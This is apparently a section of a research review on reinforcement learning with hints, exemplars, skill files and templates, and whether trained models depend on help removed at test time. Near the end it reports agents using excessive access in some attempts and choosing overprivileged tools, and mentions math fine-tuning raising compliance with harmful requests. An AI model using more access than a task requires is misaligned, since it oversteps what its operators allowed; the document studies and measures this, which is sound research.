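Removing the skill file from the training prompts may not be enough if the responses still mention it. *Context-Grounded Skill Internalization for Vision-Language Agents* (2026) describes fine-tuned models that cited named rules and instructions missing from their prompts, even after training on prompts that left out the skill. Such a reference doesn't always make an attempt fail. In three confirmed cases from models trained with the skill in the prompt, two attempts succeeded. These results all come from supervised fine-tuning. In reinforcement learning, the references would persist only if the model produced them itself and they appeared in rewarded responses.

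### High training rewards under heavy hinting

Rewards during training can also give a false impression of progress when hints supply much of the solution. In *ADHint*, Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2025) tested two earlier methods, HintGRPO and GHPO. When the model in training fails at a question, both methods give it the beginning of a stronger model's solution and lengthen this hint until an attempt succeeds. HintGRPO tries a third of the solution and then two-thirds, while GHPO tries a quarter, a half and three-quarters.

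The solutions were about 3,100 tokens long on average, and the models in training typically wrote 400 to 500 tokens. Even a third of a solution was therefore about twice as long as the model's usual response. Zhang and colleagues report that this kind of hinting can drive training rewards above 0.9, but the benchmark scores were lower than those of plain GRPO:

| Average over six visual reasoning benchmarks (%) | Plain GRPO | GHPO | HintGRPO |
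|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 48.0 | 40.1 | 40.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 56.5 | 51.8 | 43.7 |

Heavy hinting did not always hurt performance. On text-only mathematics, with different training data and a model specialized in mathematics, HintGRPO scored 53.4% and GHPO 53.5%, against 50.0% for plain GRPO. With a 32-billion-parameter vision-language model, HintGRPO trailed GRPO by only 1.8 points. The long solutions may partly explain the large losses in the smaller vision-language models, since Zhang and colleagues note that solutions in earlier datasets were often only a few hundred tokens long.

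Zhang and colleagues also tracked rewards with and without hints separately, in a version of their method that put eight hinted and eight unhinted rollouts into one GRPO group. The reward with hints kept rising while the reward without them collapsed. This could happen if, for example, seven hinted rollouts and one unhinted rollout succeed. The average reward is then 0.5, so each success has an advantage of +1 and each failure −1, for a total of +6 across the hinted rollouts and −6 across the unhinted ones. Most of the update then makes hinted responses more probable and unhinted ones less probable. In this set-up, the update also includes the hint's tokens, which pulls the model towards the stronger model's writing.

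The paper concludes that the model eventually lost the ability to reason without hints, but its benchmark results don't show a loss that large. A variant with the same description averaged 57.7% with the 7-billion-parameter model, slightly above plain GRPO. For comparison methods that crashed during training, the paper reports the last checkpoint before the crash, and this variant's score may also come from a checkpoint saved before the loss.

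None of these results measures how much benchmark scores change when hints are removed. Zhang and colleagues describe hints only as part of training, so the test prompts probably had none, though they don't state this outright. They report no benchmark scores with hints for comparison. HintGRPO and GHPO also gave hints only for the hardest questions, so the models still practised the others without help. The experiments show that a high reward on hinted attempts is a poor guide to benchmark performance, but not what would happen if every training prompt contained a hint.

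### Training with exemplars

Evidence on actual exemplars is more limited. In *SuperRL*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) tried without success to improve GRPO by placing solved problems before the training questions. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on four mathematics datasets, with one or three exemplars chosen at random from other problems in the same dataset.

| Accuracy (%) | No exemplars | One exemplar | Three exemplars |
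|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 75.5 | 74.7 | 74.5 |
| MetaMath | 81.4 | 79.3 | 82.6 |
| PRM12K | 50.5 | 48.0 | 50.6 |
| LIMO | 1.8 | 0 | 0 |

Three exemplars added about one point on MetaMath and almost nothing on PRM12K, and a single exemplar never helped. On some of the datasets, Liu and colleagues also chose exemplars with similar questions or similar solutions, but this didn't improve results significantly either.

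Liu and colleagues describe the LIMO run as a collapse, but its accuracy was very low to begin with. If a fifth of LIMO's 817 problems were in the test set, as in the split they describe for other datasets, an accuracy of 1.8% means about three correct answers. They used groups of five rollouts, and at that success rate only about 9% of groups would contain both a success and a failure, so there was hardly any training signal with or without exemplars.

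The token limit may have made things worse. The prompt and response together could contain at most 2,048 tokens, and LIMO consists of hard problems that need long reasoning. Exemplars with long solutions would have left less room for the model's own answer. Liu and colleagues don't report how long the exemplars were, so this is a guess.

Liu and colleagues also don't specify whether the test prompts contained exemplars, so it is unclear what these scores measure. If the prompts did contain them, the exemplars failed to help even while they were present. Otherwise, the results for the first three datasets suggest that a model can train with exemplars and lose at most 2.5 points without them, which would be evidence against a large dependence on exemplars.

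A direct test would be to train a model by reinforcement learning with exemplars in every training prompt, then score the same checkpoint with and without them. Nobody appears to have published such a test. Sharma kept exemplars in every training prompt, as did Mei and colleagues, but each reported only one of the two scores. Agashe and colleagues chose their design partly because they feared that constant exemplars would make the model dependent on them, but they did not measure this dependence.

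The loss of 12 to 13 points in ALFWorld can't substitute for the missing result, because skill files are not exemplars and the difference could make the loss larger or smaller. A skill file can state facts that the agent would otherwise have to discover, for example that it must switch on a lamp before an object counts as lit. If the agent reads such a fact at every step, it has little need to learn it. Sharma's exemplar contains no facts about the next puzzle. It mainly demonstrates a habit of trying and checking, and a model that has learned the habit may be able to continue it without the exemplar. But an exemplar also provides a layout and wording that the model may come to rely on copying.

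Exemplars can also vary from prompt to prompt, whereas Lu and colleagues' agent repeatedly saw the same few files, which may have made its skill more dependent on them.

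## Why can a model trained with examples on every prompt still improve without them?

Mei and colleagues provide the best evidence that keeping exemplars throughout training can be harmless. Their method, *In-Context RLVR*, does this, whereas Agashe and colleagues withdraw exemplars on a schedule. The In-Context RLVR models were always tested without exemplars, yet they scored higher than models trained only on questions without exemplars.

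The paper's main text describes an exemplar before each rollout, but according to its appendix, only six of the eight rollouts per question had one in the experiments. The other two were zero-shot, with only the question in the prompt, so the results don't show what happens when every prompt contains an exemplar. The exemplars still seem to have helped, because the comparison models were trained with eight zero-shot rollouts per question and performed worse.

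The two models, with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters, had already learned to write long chains of reasoning from the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model. Mei and colleagues trained them on about 28,000 mathematics problems using DAPO, a variant of GRPO that discards zero-signal groups and allows larger increases in the probability of unlikely tokens. The exemplars were 1,082 of the correct solutions DeepSeek-R1 wrote to another 2,000 problems, with its draft thinking removed. Each rollout with an exemplar got a random one, which usually had no particular connection to the question.

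| Average zero-shot accuracy over six mathematics benchmarks (%) | 1.5B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 46.3 | 61.8 |
| DAPO without exemplars | 53.9 | 65.3 |
| DAPO with exemplars written by DeepSeek-V3.1 | 55.7 | 66.4 |
| DAPO with exemplars written by DeepSeek-R1 | 56.4 | 67.8 |

DeepSeek-R1's exemplars added 2.5 points at both sizes. Exemplars from DeepSeek-V3.1, which isn't a reasoning model but solved the same 1,082 questions, added 1.8 and 1.1 points. This suggests that the benefit depends on what the exemplars contain and doesn't come only from extra text in the prompt. But the paper gives one score per setting, so differences of about a point could be due to chance.

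Mei and colleagues also ranked the benchmark problems by the untrained model's accuracy and divided them into thirds. On the hardest third, training with exemplars rather than without them raised accuracy from 23.1% to 26.0% for the smaller model and from 39.2% to 43.2% for the larger one. They compare relative improvements and conclude that the gains are concentrated on hard problems. In percentage points, however, the smaller model gained more on the middle third, from 90.1% to 93.5%. The larger model already solved 97.8% of that third, so it had little room to improve. Both models also did about 1 to 2 points better on tests of programming, instruction following and general knowledge, so the benefit wasn't limited to the kind of problem in the exemplars.

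### Solutions that would make good examples

Mei and colleagues explain these gains with the idea that a well-reasoned solution makes a better exemplar than a muddled or lucky one. They measure this with *Evidence Gain*. Take a response τ to a question q, and a set of exemplars that each consist of a question x and a reference solution s. The Evidence Gain of τ is

Δ(τ) = average over exemplars of [log π(s | q, τ, x) − log π(s | x)].

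It is positive if the model finds the reference solutions more probable after reading q and τ as a worked example.

To check whether Evidence Gain tracks the quality of reasoning, they sampled eight responses to each of 3,000 questions, kept the correct ones, and had another model, DeepSeek-V3.2, rate the reasoning from 1 to 5. The rank correlation between Evidence Gain and the rating was 0.41 for the smaller model and 0.44 for the larger. The correlation was lower for simpler signals: under 0.2 for the probability the model gave to its own response, and weakly negative for response length. Four human experts rated 100 of the responses, and their ratings agreed with DeepSeek-V3.2's about as well as with one another's.

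So Evidence Gain contains some information about quality, and a developer could add it to the reward. But computing it for about 12,000 responses and 100 exemplars takes around 80 hours on an H800, a data-centre GPU. In-Context RLVR avoids this computation by reversing the order, so that the reference solution comes first and the model writes its response after it.

### The reweighting identity

Bayes' rule connects the two orders. If all the probabilities come from one joint distribution over questions and solutions, then

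π(τ | x, s, q) = π(τ | x, q) · π(s | q, τ, x) / π(s | q, x).

Mei and colleagues then assume that a question without its solution says nothing about how to solve another, independently chosen question. Reading "solve x² − 5x + 6 = 0", for example, shouldn't help the model to integrate sin x. This lets them replace π(τ | x, q) with π(τ | q), and π(s | q, x) with π(s | x). Writing e for the exemplar (x, s), the result is

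π(τ | e, q) = π(τ | q) · wₑ(τ), where wₑ(τ) = π(s | q, τ, x) / π(s | x).

The few-shot policy is therefore the zero-shot policy multiplied by a weight, and the logarithm of the weight, averaged over exemplars, is the Evidence Gain. Substituting this into the objective for training with exemplars gives

J_few = E[r(τ) · w(τ)], with τ sampled from π(· | q),

where w(τ) is the average of wₑ(τ) over exemplars. This looks like ordinary zero-shot training, except that a correct response now earns w(τ) instead of 1.

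For example, suppose that a model has three possible responses to a question. The numbers are invented.

| Response | Zero-shot probability | Weight | Few-shot probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and clearly reasoned | 0.20 | 1.50 | 0.30 |
| Correct by luck | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.24 |
| Wrong | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.46 |

In zero-shot training, the lucky response is the more common of the two correct ones, so it is reinforced more. With exemplars, the clearly reasoned response is more common, so the model learns to prefer it. If this preference carries over through the shared weights, the model will reason better on bare questions too. Mei and colleagues explain their results this way.

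### Two ways to earn more reward

The identity doesn't guarantee that zero-shot performance will improve. For a single question, let p be the probability of success without an exemplar and w̄ the average weight of the correct zero-shot responses. The probability of success with an exemplar is then

p_h = p · w̄.

In the example, p is 0.50 and w̄ is 1.08, so p_h is 0.54. Training can raise p_h by raising p, which is what users need, or by raising w̄. The table shows three ways to reach 90% with exemplars.

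| Invented outcomes | Success without exemplar (p) | Average weight (w̄) | Success with exemplar (p_h) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 1.08 | 54% |
| Skill carries over fully | 83% | 1.08 | 90% |
| Only the weight grows | 50% | 1.80 | 90% |
| Weight grows and zero-shot skill falls | 45% | 2.00 | 90% |

By the identity, log wₑ(τ) equals log π(τ | e, q) − log π(τ | q), which is the reliance of the response τ on the exemplar e, so reliance grows with the weight. A solution that would make a good exemplar is then also one that the model is more likely to write after reading an exemplar. Mei and colleagues found that the average Evidence Gain of correct responses rose steadily during training, and rose more than under plain DAPO. They treat this as a sign of better reasoning, but under their identity it could equally be a sign of reliance. The better evidence for improved reasoning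 is that DeepSeek-V3.2 also rated the responses higher and that the zero-shot benchmark scores went up.

The gradient of the objective shows the same ambiguity. For one exemplar, it is the sum of two terms:

E[r(τ) · wₑ(τ) · ∇log π(τ | q)] + E[r(τ) · wₑ(τ) · ∇log wₑ(τ)].

The left-hand term is zero-shot training with reweighted rewards. The right-hand term changes those weights, and the phrase "reweighted rewards" doesn't cover it because an ordinary reward doesn't depend on the model's parameters. If the policy were a lookup table, the two terms would cancel exactly for the zero-shot entries, and p would never change.

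Language models aren't lookup tables, but they can still fail to improve without exemplars even if every assumption behind the identity holds. Suppose half of the solutions a model might read are good and half are poor, and it answers the next question correctly 54% of the time after a good one and 46% after a poor one. Without a solution to read, it succeeds 50% of the time, the average of the two. If training shows it only good solutions, it could learn to match the quality of the solution it has just read. Its success rate might then rise to 90% after good solutions and fall to 10% after poor ones, which would leave its success rate without an exemplar at 50%.

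This outcome is less likely in Mei and colleagues' experiments because two of the eight rollouts for each question have no exemplars. If we ignore how DAPO compares rollouts within a group, three-quarters of the reward comes from p · w̄ and a quarter comes from p alone. A model that always succeeds with exemplars but only half the time without them would get an average reward of 0.875, which a higher p could still increase. If all eight rollouts had exemplars, the same model would already get a reward of 1, and a higher p could not increase it.

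### Do the assumptions hold?

Mei and colleagues call the identity exact under their assumptions, but their measurements show that the assumptions fail for the 7-billion-parameter model. The few-shot probabilities of all possible responses add up to 1, so the weights of the model's zero-shot responses must average 1, as they do in the three-response example. The average of an exponential is never less than the exponential of the average, so the average Evidence Gain can't be above zero.

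Mei and colleagues report average Evidence Gains for the correct responses at each quality rating:

| Quality rating | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B model | −0.93 | −0.83 | 1.05 | 3.35 | 4.86 |
| 7B model | 9.57 | 9.80 | 12.59 | 15.00 | 15.71 |

About 70% of the larger model's responses were correct. If they all had an Evidence Gain of only 9.57, their weights would be about 14,000, and the average over all responses would be at least 10,000 instead of the required 1. The smaller model's average is probably also above 1. A gain of 3.35 means a weight of about 28, so the average would exceed 1 if just 4% of all its responses were correct and had a rating of 4.

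The larger model probably assigns a higher probability to a reference solution after almost any worked solution, just because the worked solution shows the layout and style. If the model's probabilities came from a consistent joint distribution, its own typical responses could not have this effect. But a language model need not be consistent in this way, since it learns to predict text in order and can give incompatible probabilities when the same two problems appear in the opposite order.

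Mei and colleagues tested the assumption that a bare question doesn't affect the answer to another. They placed unrelated questions before 100 questions with known responses, and the log-probability of a response changed by 3.84% on average. Even a small percentage change can be large in absolute terms for long responses, because their log-probabilities are very negative. For a response with a log-probability of −1,000, a 3.84% change is about 38, whereas the average Evidence Gains of the best-rated and worst-rated responses differ by only about 6. Such errors may partly cancel over many questions, but the test doesn't show that they are negligible.

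Part of the argument holds despite these problems. If we define the weight as the few-shot probability of a response divided by its zero-shot probability, then p_h = p · w̄ is true of any model that can produce the same responses on both prompts. A factor common to all responses to a question also wouldn't change which of them the exemplars favour, and Mei and colleagues stress that training depends on relative differences. The doubtful step is the claim that exemplars favour a response in proportion to its value as an exemplar. Comparing the measured Evidence Gain and reliance of each response would test this claim directly.

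The theory therefore explains why exemplars might improve reasoning, but it can't rule out that a model improves only when it has them. The zero-shot scores show that reliance on exemplars didn't dominate in these experiments. The few-shot scores, which would show how much more weight the model gave to exemplars after training, are missing.

### Hints on every prompt

Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) ran a cleaner test of permanent help in *QuestA*. They put a hint, the beginning of a solution, into every training prompt and tested the models without hints. Their main model, Nemotron-1.5B, had already learned to write long reasoning, as had the models in the exemplar experiments. All three training runs in the table lasted 2,000 steps.

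| Hints in training | Average over five mathematics benchmarks, tested without hints (%) |
|---|---|
| Before training | 53.1 |
| None | 60.4 |
| First half of the solution throughout | 60.3 |
| First half for 100 steps, then first quarter for 1,900 | 63.3 |

The model that always saw half of the solution in training improved by 7 points on questions without hints, about as much as the model trained without hints. The model that moved to shorter hints did better than both. It never trained on a question without a hint, and Li and colleagues saw no further gain when they added a final stage without hints. They also trained a second reasoning model, DeepScaleR-1.5B, with half-solutions for 750 steps, and its average score without hints rose from 36.3% to 42.8%.

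The shorter hints may work better because they change the task less. Li and colleagues counted how often the untrained Nemotron model solved about 26,000 difficult problems with hints of different lengths. From their counts, its average success rate was 57% without a hint, 61% with a quarter of the solution and 90% with half. Most of the long training run therefore used hints that initially raised the success rate by only about 4 percentage points.

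They also kept the hints from making training too easy by using only problems that the model solved in at most four of eight attempts with the hint. This filter avoids the slowdown seen in the toy model of partial carry-over, but it makes hint lengths harder to compare, because the model with shorter hints may have done better because it had more problems to learn from. For the untrained model, about 1,850 problems pass the filter with half of the solution as a hint, and about 10,650 pass with a quarter. Problems for the second stage were selected using the partly trained model, so the actual numbers were different.

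### When permanent help might be harmless

The table sets these two cases beside the clearest case of harm, Lu and colleagues' agent that kept its skill files throughout training.

| | Exemplars in mathematics | Partial solutions in mathematics | Skill files in household tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training rollouts with help | 75% | 100% | 100% |
| Model already trained for long reasoning | Yes | Yes | No |
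| What the help is about | Other questions | The same question | The same type of task |
| Variety of the help | 1,082 exemplars | A different hint for each question | Up to six files |
| Score without help, compared with training without help | +2.5 points | −0.2 or +2.8 points | −6.3 points |

The cases differ in so many ways that any explanation of the different outcomes is a hypothesis.

A model that can already reason at length may carry more of what it learns over to the bare question. In Qu and colleagues' explanation, carry-over depends on the model going back over early steps, which reasoning models often do. They add that earlier work on models with short responses had to adjust the length of the partial solution during training, while they could keep it fixed. Liu and colleagues' weak results with random exemplars may also fit this explanation, since their model had not been trained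 to reason at length. But nobody seems to have compared a reasoning model with an ordinary one in the same set-up.

Exemplars about unrelated questions might be safer because the model can't copy an answer or a crucial step from them. They aren't necessary, though, because Li and colleagues' hints contained part of the solution the model had to find, and training with those hints still improved its performance without them.

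It may matter more whether the help contains something the model can't work out from the question. In an extreme case, *Watch and Learn* (2026) trained vision-language models on tasks whose rule appeared only in the demonstrations. Removing the demonstrations lowered the trained models' accuracy by 42 to 63 points, much more than it lowered the untrained model's. Shuffling the images or answers among the demonstrations lowered accuracy by 33 to 52 points. These models were supposed to depend on their demonstrations, because the question alone didn't determine the answer. The training methods included ordinary fine-tuning, so the size of the drop may not apply to reinforcement learning. A mathematics problem, by contrast, contains everything needed to solve it. Skill files, with their facts about the simulated household, fall somewhere in between.

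Riché and Warncke's fine-tuning results with rephrased prompts suggest that variety could help too. Mei and colleagues used the full set of 1,082 exemplars in every run that included exemplars, so their results don't show whether a single exemplar would have worked as well.

The amount of help at the start is another possible explanation. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) trained an agent by reinforcement learning with a long prompt that described its environment and included a reminder not to use more access than a task required. The prompt contained no solved examples. The test replaced the long prompt with a single line and used 206 tasks, with 1,648 attempts for each combination of model and prompt.

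| Tasks completed safely (%) | Long prompt | One-line prompt | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 61.65 | 57.95 | 3.70 |
| After training | 97.63 | 97.39 | 0.24 |

The gap between the two prompts almost disappeared even though the long prompt stayed in place during training, partly because of a ceiling effect. In log-odds, the gap fell only from about 0.15 to 0.10, while performance on the one-line prompt rose by about 3.3. In the toy model's terms, nearly all of the learning went into skill that the agent could use with either prompt. The agent also seems to have had a single fixed prompt rather than a large pool of variants, so variety may not be necessary when the long prompt helps only a little.

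A small gap at the start doesn't guarantee a small one at the end. Before training, Lu and colleagues' agent scored only 6 points higher with skill files than without them, but the gap grew to about 13. The initial success rate doesn't determine whether a model will improve without examples either. Mei and colleagues' models solved about 51% and 70% of sampled training questions before training, so they had many successes to learn from without exemplars. But Li and colleagues got their result with much harder problems. By their count, even with a quarter of the solution in the prompt, the untrained model succeeded in only about 22% of attempts at the problems that passed the filter.

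Experiments could separate these explanations by changing one condition at a time. Mei and colleagues' set-up would suit this well, because they have so far varied only who wrote the exemplars. One pair of runs could put an exemplar before all eight rollouts, with the same exemplar throughout one run and exemplars drawn from all 1,082 in the other. Another could repeat the training with an ordinary instruction-following model of the same size. Each trained model would need testing with and without exemplars.

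## How does this differ from other mismatches between training and test prompts?

Removing an exemplar can remove information about how to solve the task, cues about the output format, and some of the prompt's length and layout. Only the first of these is task knowledge. Sharma's Countdown exemplar provides all three, since it demonstrates trying and checking, shows what a finished answer looks like, and adds a few sentences before the question.

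When a model does worse without its exemplar, the remedy depends on what the exemplar provided. If the model only lacks a cue about how to write its final answer, one sentence of instructions may restore the score. If it can't find a method without the exemplar, the developer probably has to keep the exemplar or train the model further.

Method and format sometimes overlap. Sharma's exemplar led to longer responses, which are partly a matter of style but also gave the model room to search. Rewording the instructions hadn't helped, so the exemplar seems to have supplied more than a format.

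### How much a template matters before and after training

A *template* is the fixed text that a developer puts around every question. Changing the template but not the questions shows how much format matters. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) did this in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, using Qwen2.5-Math, a family of open-weight mathematics models, before any reinforcement learning.

| Average over five mathematics benchmarks, before reinforcement learning (%) | 1.5B model | 7B model |
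|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 33.1 | 38.2 |
| Qwen's chat template | 24.2 | 26.5 |
| Four exemplars | 19.7 | 23.8 |
| R1 template | 7.9 | 0.0 |

The R1 template describes a conversation in which an assistant writes its reasoning inside one pair of tags and its answer inside another. It contains no mathematics, but it lowered the larger model's score from 38.2% to zero. Adding four examples to the prompt also lowered the scores, so these models did better without them. Liu, Chen and colleagues suspect that Qwen's developers had trained the models on questions followed directly by answers, which would make a question alone the most familiar prompt.

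They then trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning with each of three prompts: the question alone, Qwen's template and the R1 template. All three runs reached about 40% when given a suitable set of training questions. The run with the R1 template therefore gained about 32 points and the run with bare questions about 7, although both started from the same weights. Most of the larger gain probably came from recovering skill that the template had suppressed.

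The choice of training questions mattered most when the template suited the model poorly. With the R1 template, a narrow set of questions led to a lower final score. With Qwen's template, the best result came from training on grade-school problems, which are much easier than the test problems. Liu, Chen and colleagues conclude that such training mainly reinforces reasoning the model can already do.

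These runs show that a model can learn to do well with very different templates. But the paper reports one curve for each combination of template and question set, so we can't tell whether a model trained with one template would also do well with another.

### Changing the template after training

Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning*, ran that cross-test with supervised fine-tuning. They trained Llama-2-7B-chat on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, separately with each of five templates, then tested each resulting model with all five. The table shows two of the templates, a minimal one and the one from Alpaca, an earlier instruction-following model.

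| GSM8K accuracy (%) | Tested with minimal template | Tested with Alpaca template |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 15.3 | 9.1 |
| Fine-tuned with minimal template | 33.0 | 27.0 |
| Fine-tuned with Alpaca template | 6.1 | 34.0 |

The model fine-tuned with the Alpaca template had the highest score in the table when tested with that template, but with the minimal template it scored less than half of what it had scored before fine-tuning. Neither template contains a solved problem, so a model can fall below its starting point without losing any information from its prompt. The loss also depended on the direction of the change, since the model fine-tuned with the minimal template lost only 6 points when tested with the Alpaca template.

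Lyu and colleagues, who were mainly interested in safety, recommend creating a mismatch on purpose by adding a safety prompt only at test time. Fine-tuning on mathematics made the model more willing to comply with harmful requests. When training and testing used the same plain chat template, the model gave harmful responses to 11% of a set of direct requests. Adding the safety prompt at test time cut this to about 1%, while mathematics accuracy fell from 33.4% to 30.0%.

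Reinforcement learning can produce a similar dependence on layout. Aissi, Romac and colleagues (*Reinforcement Learning for Aligning Large Language Models Agents with Interactive Environments*, 2024) wrote four prompts with the same information: the goal, the possible actions, what the agent could see and what it was carrying. One prompt separated these with line breaks, another changed their order, a third put them in tags and a fourth put them in ordinary prose. They trained small language models with *proximal policy optimization* (PPO), the algorithm GRPO modifies.

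Two of the models completed over 90% of household tasks with the line-break prompt after training on it, up from at most 45% before. Success fell by about 30% in some cases when only the layout or wording of the prompt changed. The models are small and old by current standards, so the drop may be a different size in newer ones.

Aissi and colleagues also compared the models' internal representations of the prompts using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two representations point in the same direction. Similarity was above 0.99 for different situations in the same layout, but only about 0.4 to 0.55 for the same situation in different layouts. Both figures were almost the same before and after training, so reinforcement learning neither created nor removed the separation between layouts.

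Image generators also have this problem. In *PromptRL*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite the prompts of GenEval, which tests whether generated images match their descriptions.

| GenEval score | Original prompts | Rewritten prompts |
|---|---|---|
| SD3, before reinforcement learning | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| FlowGRPO | 0.92 | 0.81 |
| DiffusionNFT | 0.88 | 0.77 |

FlowGRPO and DiffusionNFT are methods for training image generators by reinforcement learning. Rewriting the prompts helped SD3, which had no such training, and hurt the two models that did. Wang, Zhang and colleagues describe the rewritten prompts as having the same meaning. If SD3 is a fair starting point for both, FlowGRPO gained 0.34 on the original prompts and 0.18 on the rewritten ones, so it kept about half of its improvement. A language model trained with exemplars might similarly lose part of its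 gain just because a prompt without them differs from those it was trained on.

### Skill that one format hides

A score of zero in one format doesn't prove that a model has lost a skill. Hao, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Multi-Step Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Collapses and How Supervisory Signals Fix It*, trained small models to call software tools. During GRPO, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct began opening tool calls and immediately ending its turn. Its score on the benchmark it trained on fell from 3.5% to zero.

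They also tested it on ACEBench, a benchmark with unfamiliar tools, using two formats for the tool calls.

| ACEBench average (%) | Format used in training | ACEBench's own format |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 31.6 | 26.0 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 24.1 | 0.0 |
| After GRPO | 0.0 | 24.8 |

The GRPO model failed completely in the format it had trained on but did almost as well as the untrained model in the unfamiliar one. Supervised fine-tuning had the opposite effect. A developer who tested only one format would conclude that one method had destroyed the model's ability and the other had mostly preserved it. GRPO's 24.8% in the unfamiliar format is slightly below the untrained score, so it is evidence that GRPO left the old skill intact, not that it taught a new one.

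A different model, Qwen3-1.7B, improved from 12.5% to 20% on the training benchmark after supervised fine-tuning, then fell to zero during reinforcement learning. Hao and colleagues blame inconsistent formatting between the two stages. Qwen3 normally writes its reasoning between a pair of tags, and a developer can turn this off by inserting an empty pair. The fine-tuning examples had no tags, but the reinforcement learning runs inserted an empty pair before every action.

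This can't be the whole explanation, because the same model also fell to 1.5% when Hao and colleagues used GRPO without fine-tuning it first. Another mismatch may have contributed, since they inserted the empty tags when the model acted but removed them for the updates. If the updates then computed each response's probability without the tags, they had the same flaw as sampling with a hint and updating without it.

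### A long prompt the model hardly needed

*Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* gives the clearest example of a prompt mismatch that did little harm. Cutting the agent's long training prompt to one line lowered its rate of safe success by only 0.24 percentage points, or four attempts out of 1,648. The paper cites Lyu and colleagues as its reason for checking whether the agent had come to depend on the prompt.

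The test included a third prompt, which kept the description of the environment but left out the reminders about access. This comes close to removing one kind of information while keeping the format. The trained agent scored the same as with the full prompt, and the untrained agent lost only 0.7 points. The untrained agent lost 3.7 points with the one-line prompt, which also dropped instructions about the interface. So it seems to have benefited more from being told how the environment worked than from the reminders.

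Although the overall score was high, the trained agent used excessive access, the behaviour that the reminders addressed, more often when the prompt was shortened. It did so in 0.73% of attempts with the full prompt (about 12 attempts), 0.97% without the reminders (about 16) and 1.46% with the one-line prompt (about 24). The rate therefore doubled between the full prompt and the one-line prompt, but from a very low level.

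The prompt test also calls for caution because it used only the best of three training runs, which scored 97.63% on these tasks, while the other two scored about 86%. In addition, the agent relied more on instructions in a less familiar setting. On ToolPrivBench, an outside benchmark, it chose tools with unnecessary privileges in 45.0% of cases, almost the same as the untrained agent's 45.2%. When the prompt asked for restraint, the trained agent's rate fell to 37.9% and the untrained agent's to 41.2%. Training made the agent respond more strongly to the request but hardly changed what it did by default.

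This agent coped much better with a changed prompt than the models in the template experiments did, possibly because only its instructions changed. It still worked through the same tools and environment, which could provide cues about the expected format at every step. A mathematics model that answers in a single response gets no such cues.

### When adding exemplars does harm

The opposite mismatch occurs when developers train a model on questions alone and users then add examples to the prompt. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *From Harm to Help*, tested this with five reasoning models, three from the Qwen3 family and two trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. For each test question, they retrieved the most similar problems from a large collection and added them to the prompt with long solutions by DeepSeek-R1.

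All five models did worse with the exemplars. On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, one exemplar lowered accuracy by roughly 6–16% and three lowered it by up to 35%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the drops were 1–5% with one exemplar and 4–8% with three. Even the models trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions did worse when the prompt included more of them.

Wang, Liang and colleagues propose two causes. In *semantic misleading*, the model treats a similar question as the same question and copies steps from the exemplar. In *strategy transfer failure*, it fails to extract the useful method and adapt it. For example, one exemplar listed all pairs of neighbouring positions to rule them out. The test question was about choosing chairs in a row so that nobody sat between two other people, which means ruling out groups of three neighbouring chairs. The model ruled out pairs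 instead, a stricter condition that gives the wrong count.

Wang, Liang and colleagues' example of semantic misleading is less convincing. The task was to arrange the digits 1 to 8 into a number divisible by 22, and the model concluded that the digits in odd positions and the digits in even positions must each add up to 18. The researchers treat this as a mistake copied from the exemplar. The model may have copied it, but it is correct. The eight digits add up to 36, and for divisibility by 11 the two sums must differ by a multiple of 11. The difference must also be even because the total is even, and it can't be 22 because four of the digits would then have to add up to 7, which is impossible, so the two sums must be equal.

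A further test suggests that the exemplars did harm both when the model reasoned and when it wrote its final answer. The model reasoned with an exemplar in the prompt. The exemplar was then removed, and the model wrote its final answer from the question and its reasoning. This worked better than keeping the exemplar throughout but not as well as never using one, so some of the harm must have come from the reasoning stage.

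The exemplars may still have contained useful information. In another method, the model compared the exemplar's question with the new one, wrote down which techniques might transfer, and then solved the new question without seeing the exemplar's solution. On AIME 2025, this raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score from 42.0% without exemplars to 48.0%. But most of the gain could have come from extra computation, since taking the most common of three ordinary answers gave 46.7%. With 30 problems and five runs, the remaining difference is two answers out of 150.

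None of this shows that reinforcement learning caused the harm. The models trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs learned by imitation, and Wang, Liang and colleagues didn't compare any model with an earlier version of itself. Exemplars also lowered the scores of the Qwen2.5-Math models before any reinforcement learning. *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt* (2026) reports a related problem in ordinary instruction-tuned models. Altering the questions in exemplars could substantially lower accuracy on sentiment classification, logic and mathematics word problems, even though every answer was still correct.

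Newer models can still benefit from exemplars. In *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026), models had to track positions on a graph whose points were named after fruit. GPT-6.1-Terra exceeded 80% accuracy with 32 exemplars. Its reasoning was turned off and its answers were limited to 16 tokens, so the exemplars had little reasoning to disrupt.

### Controls that would separate the causes

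Suppose a model trained with exemplars scores 80% with one in its prompt and 50% without. Four other test prompts could help explain the difference. The table shows idealized results for a model that needed only one thing from the exemplar. These results assume that exemplars from another task use the same answer format.

| Invented scores (%) | Needs the format cue | Needs the length | Needs the layout | Needs the information |
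|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format instructions, no exemplar | 80 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Filler text of equal length | 50 | 80 | 50 | 50 |
| Exemplar from another task | 80 | 80 | 80 | 50 |
| Exemplar with a wrong solution | 80 | 80 | 80 | 50 or less |

Real results would probably fall between these values, because a model can need several things at once. As with the two-by-two test, the same tests should be run on the untrained model. Reading the failed responses would also help. If many contain the right answer in a form that the checking program can't recognize, the model has a format problem and the 50% understates its skill.

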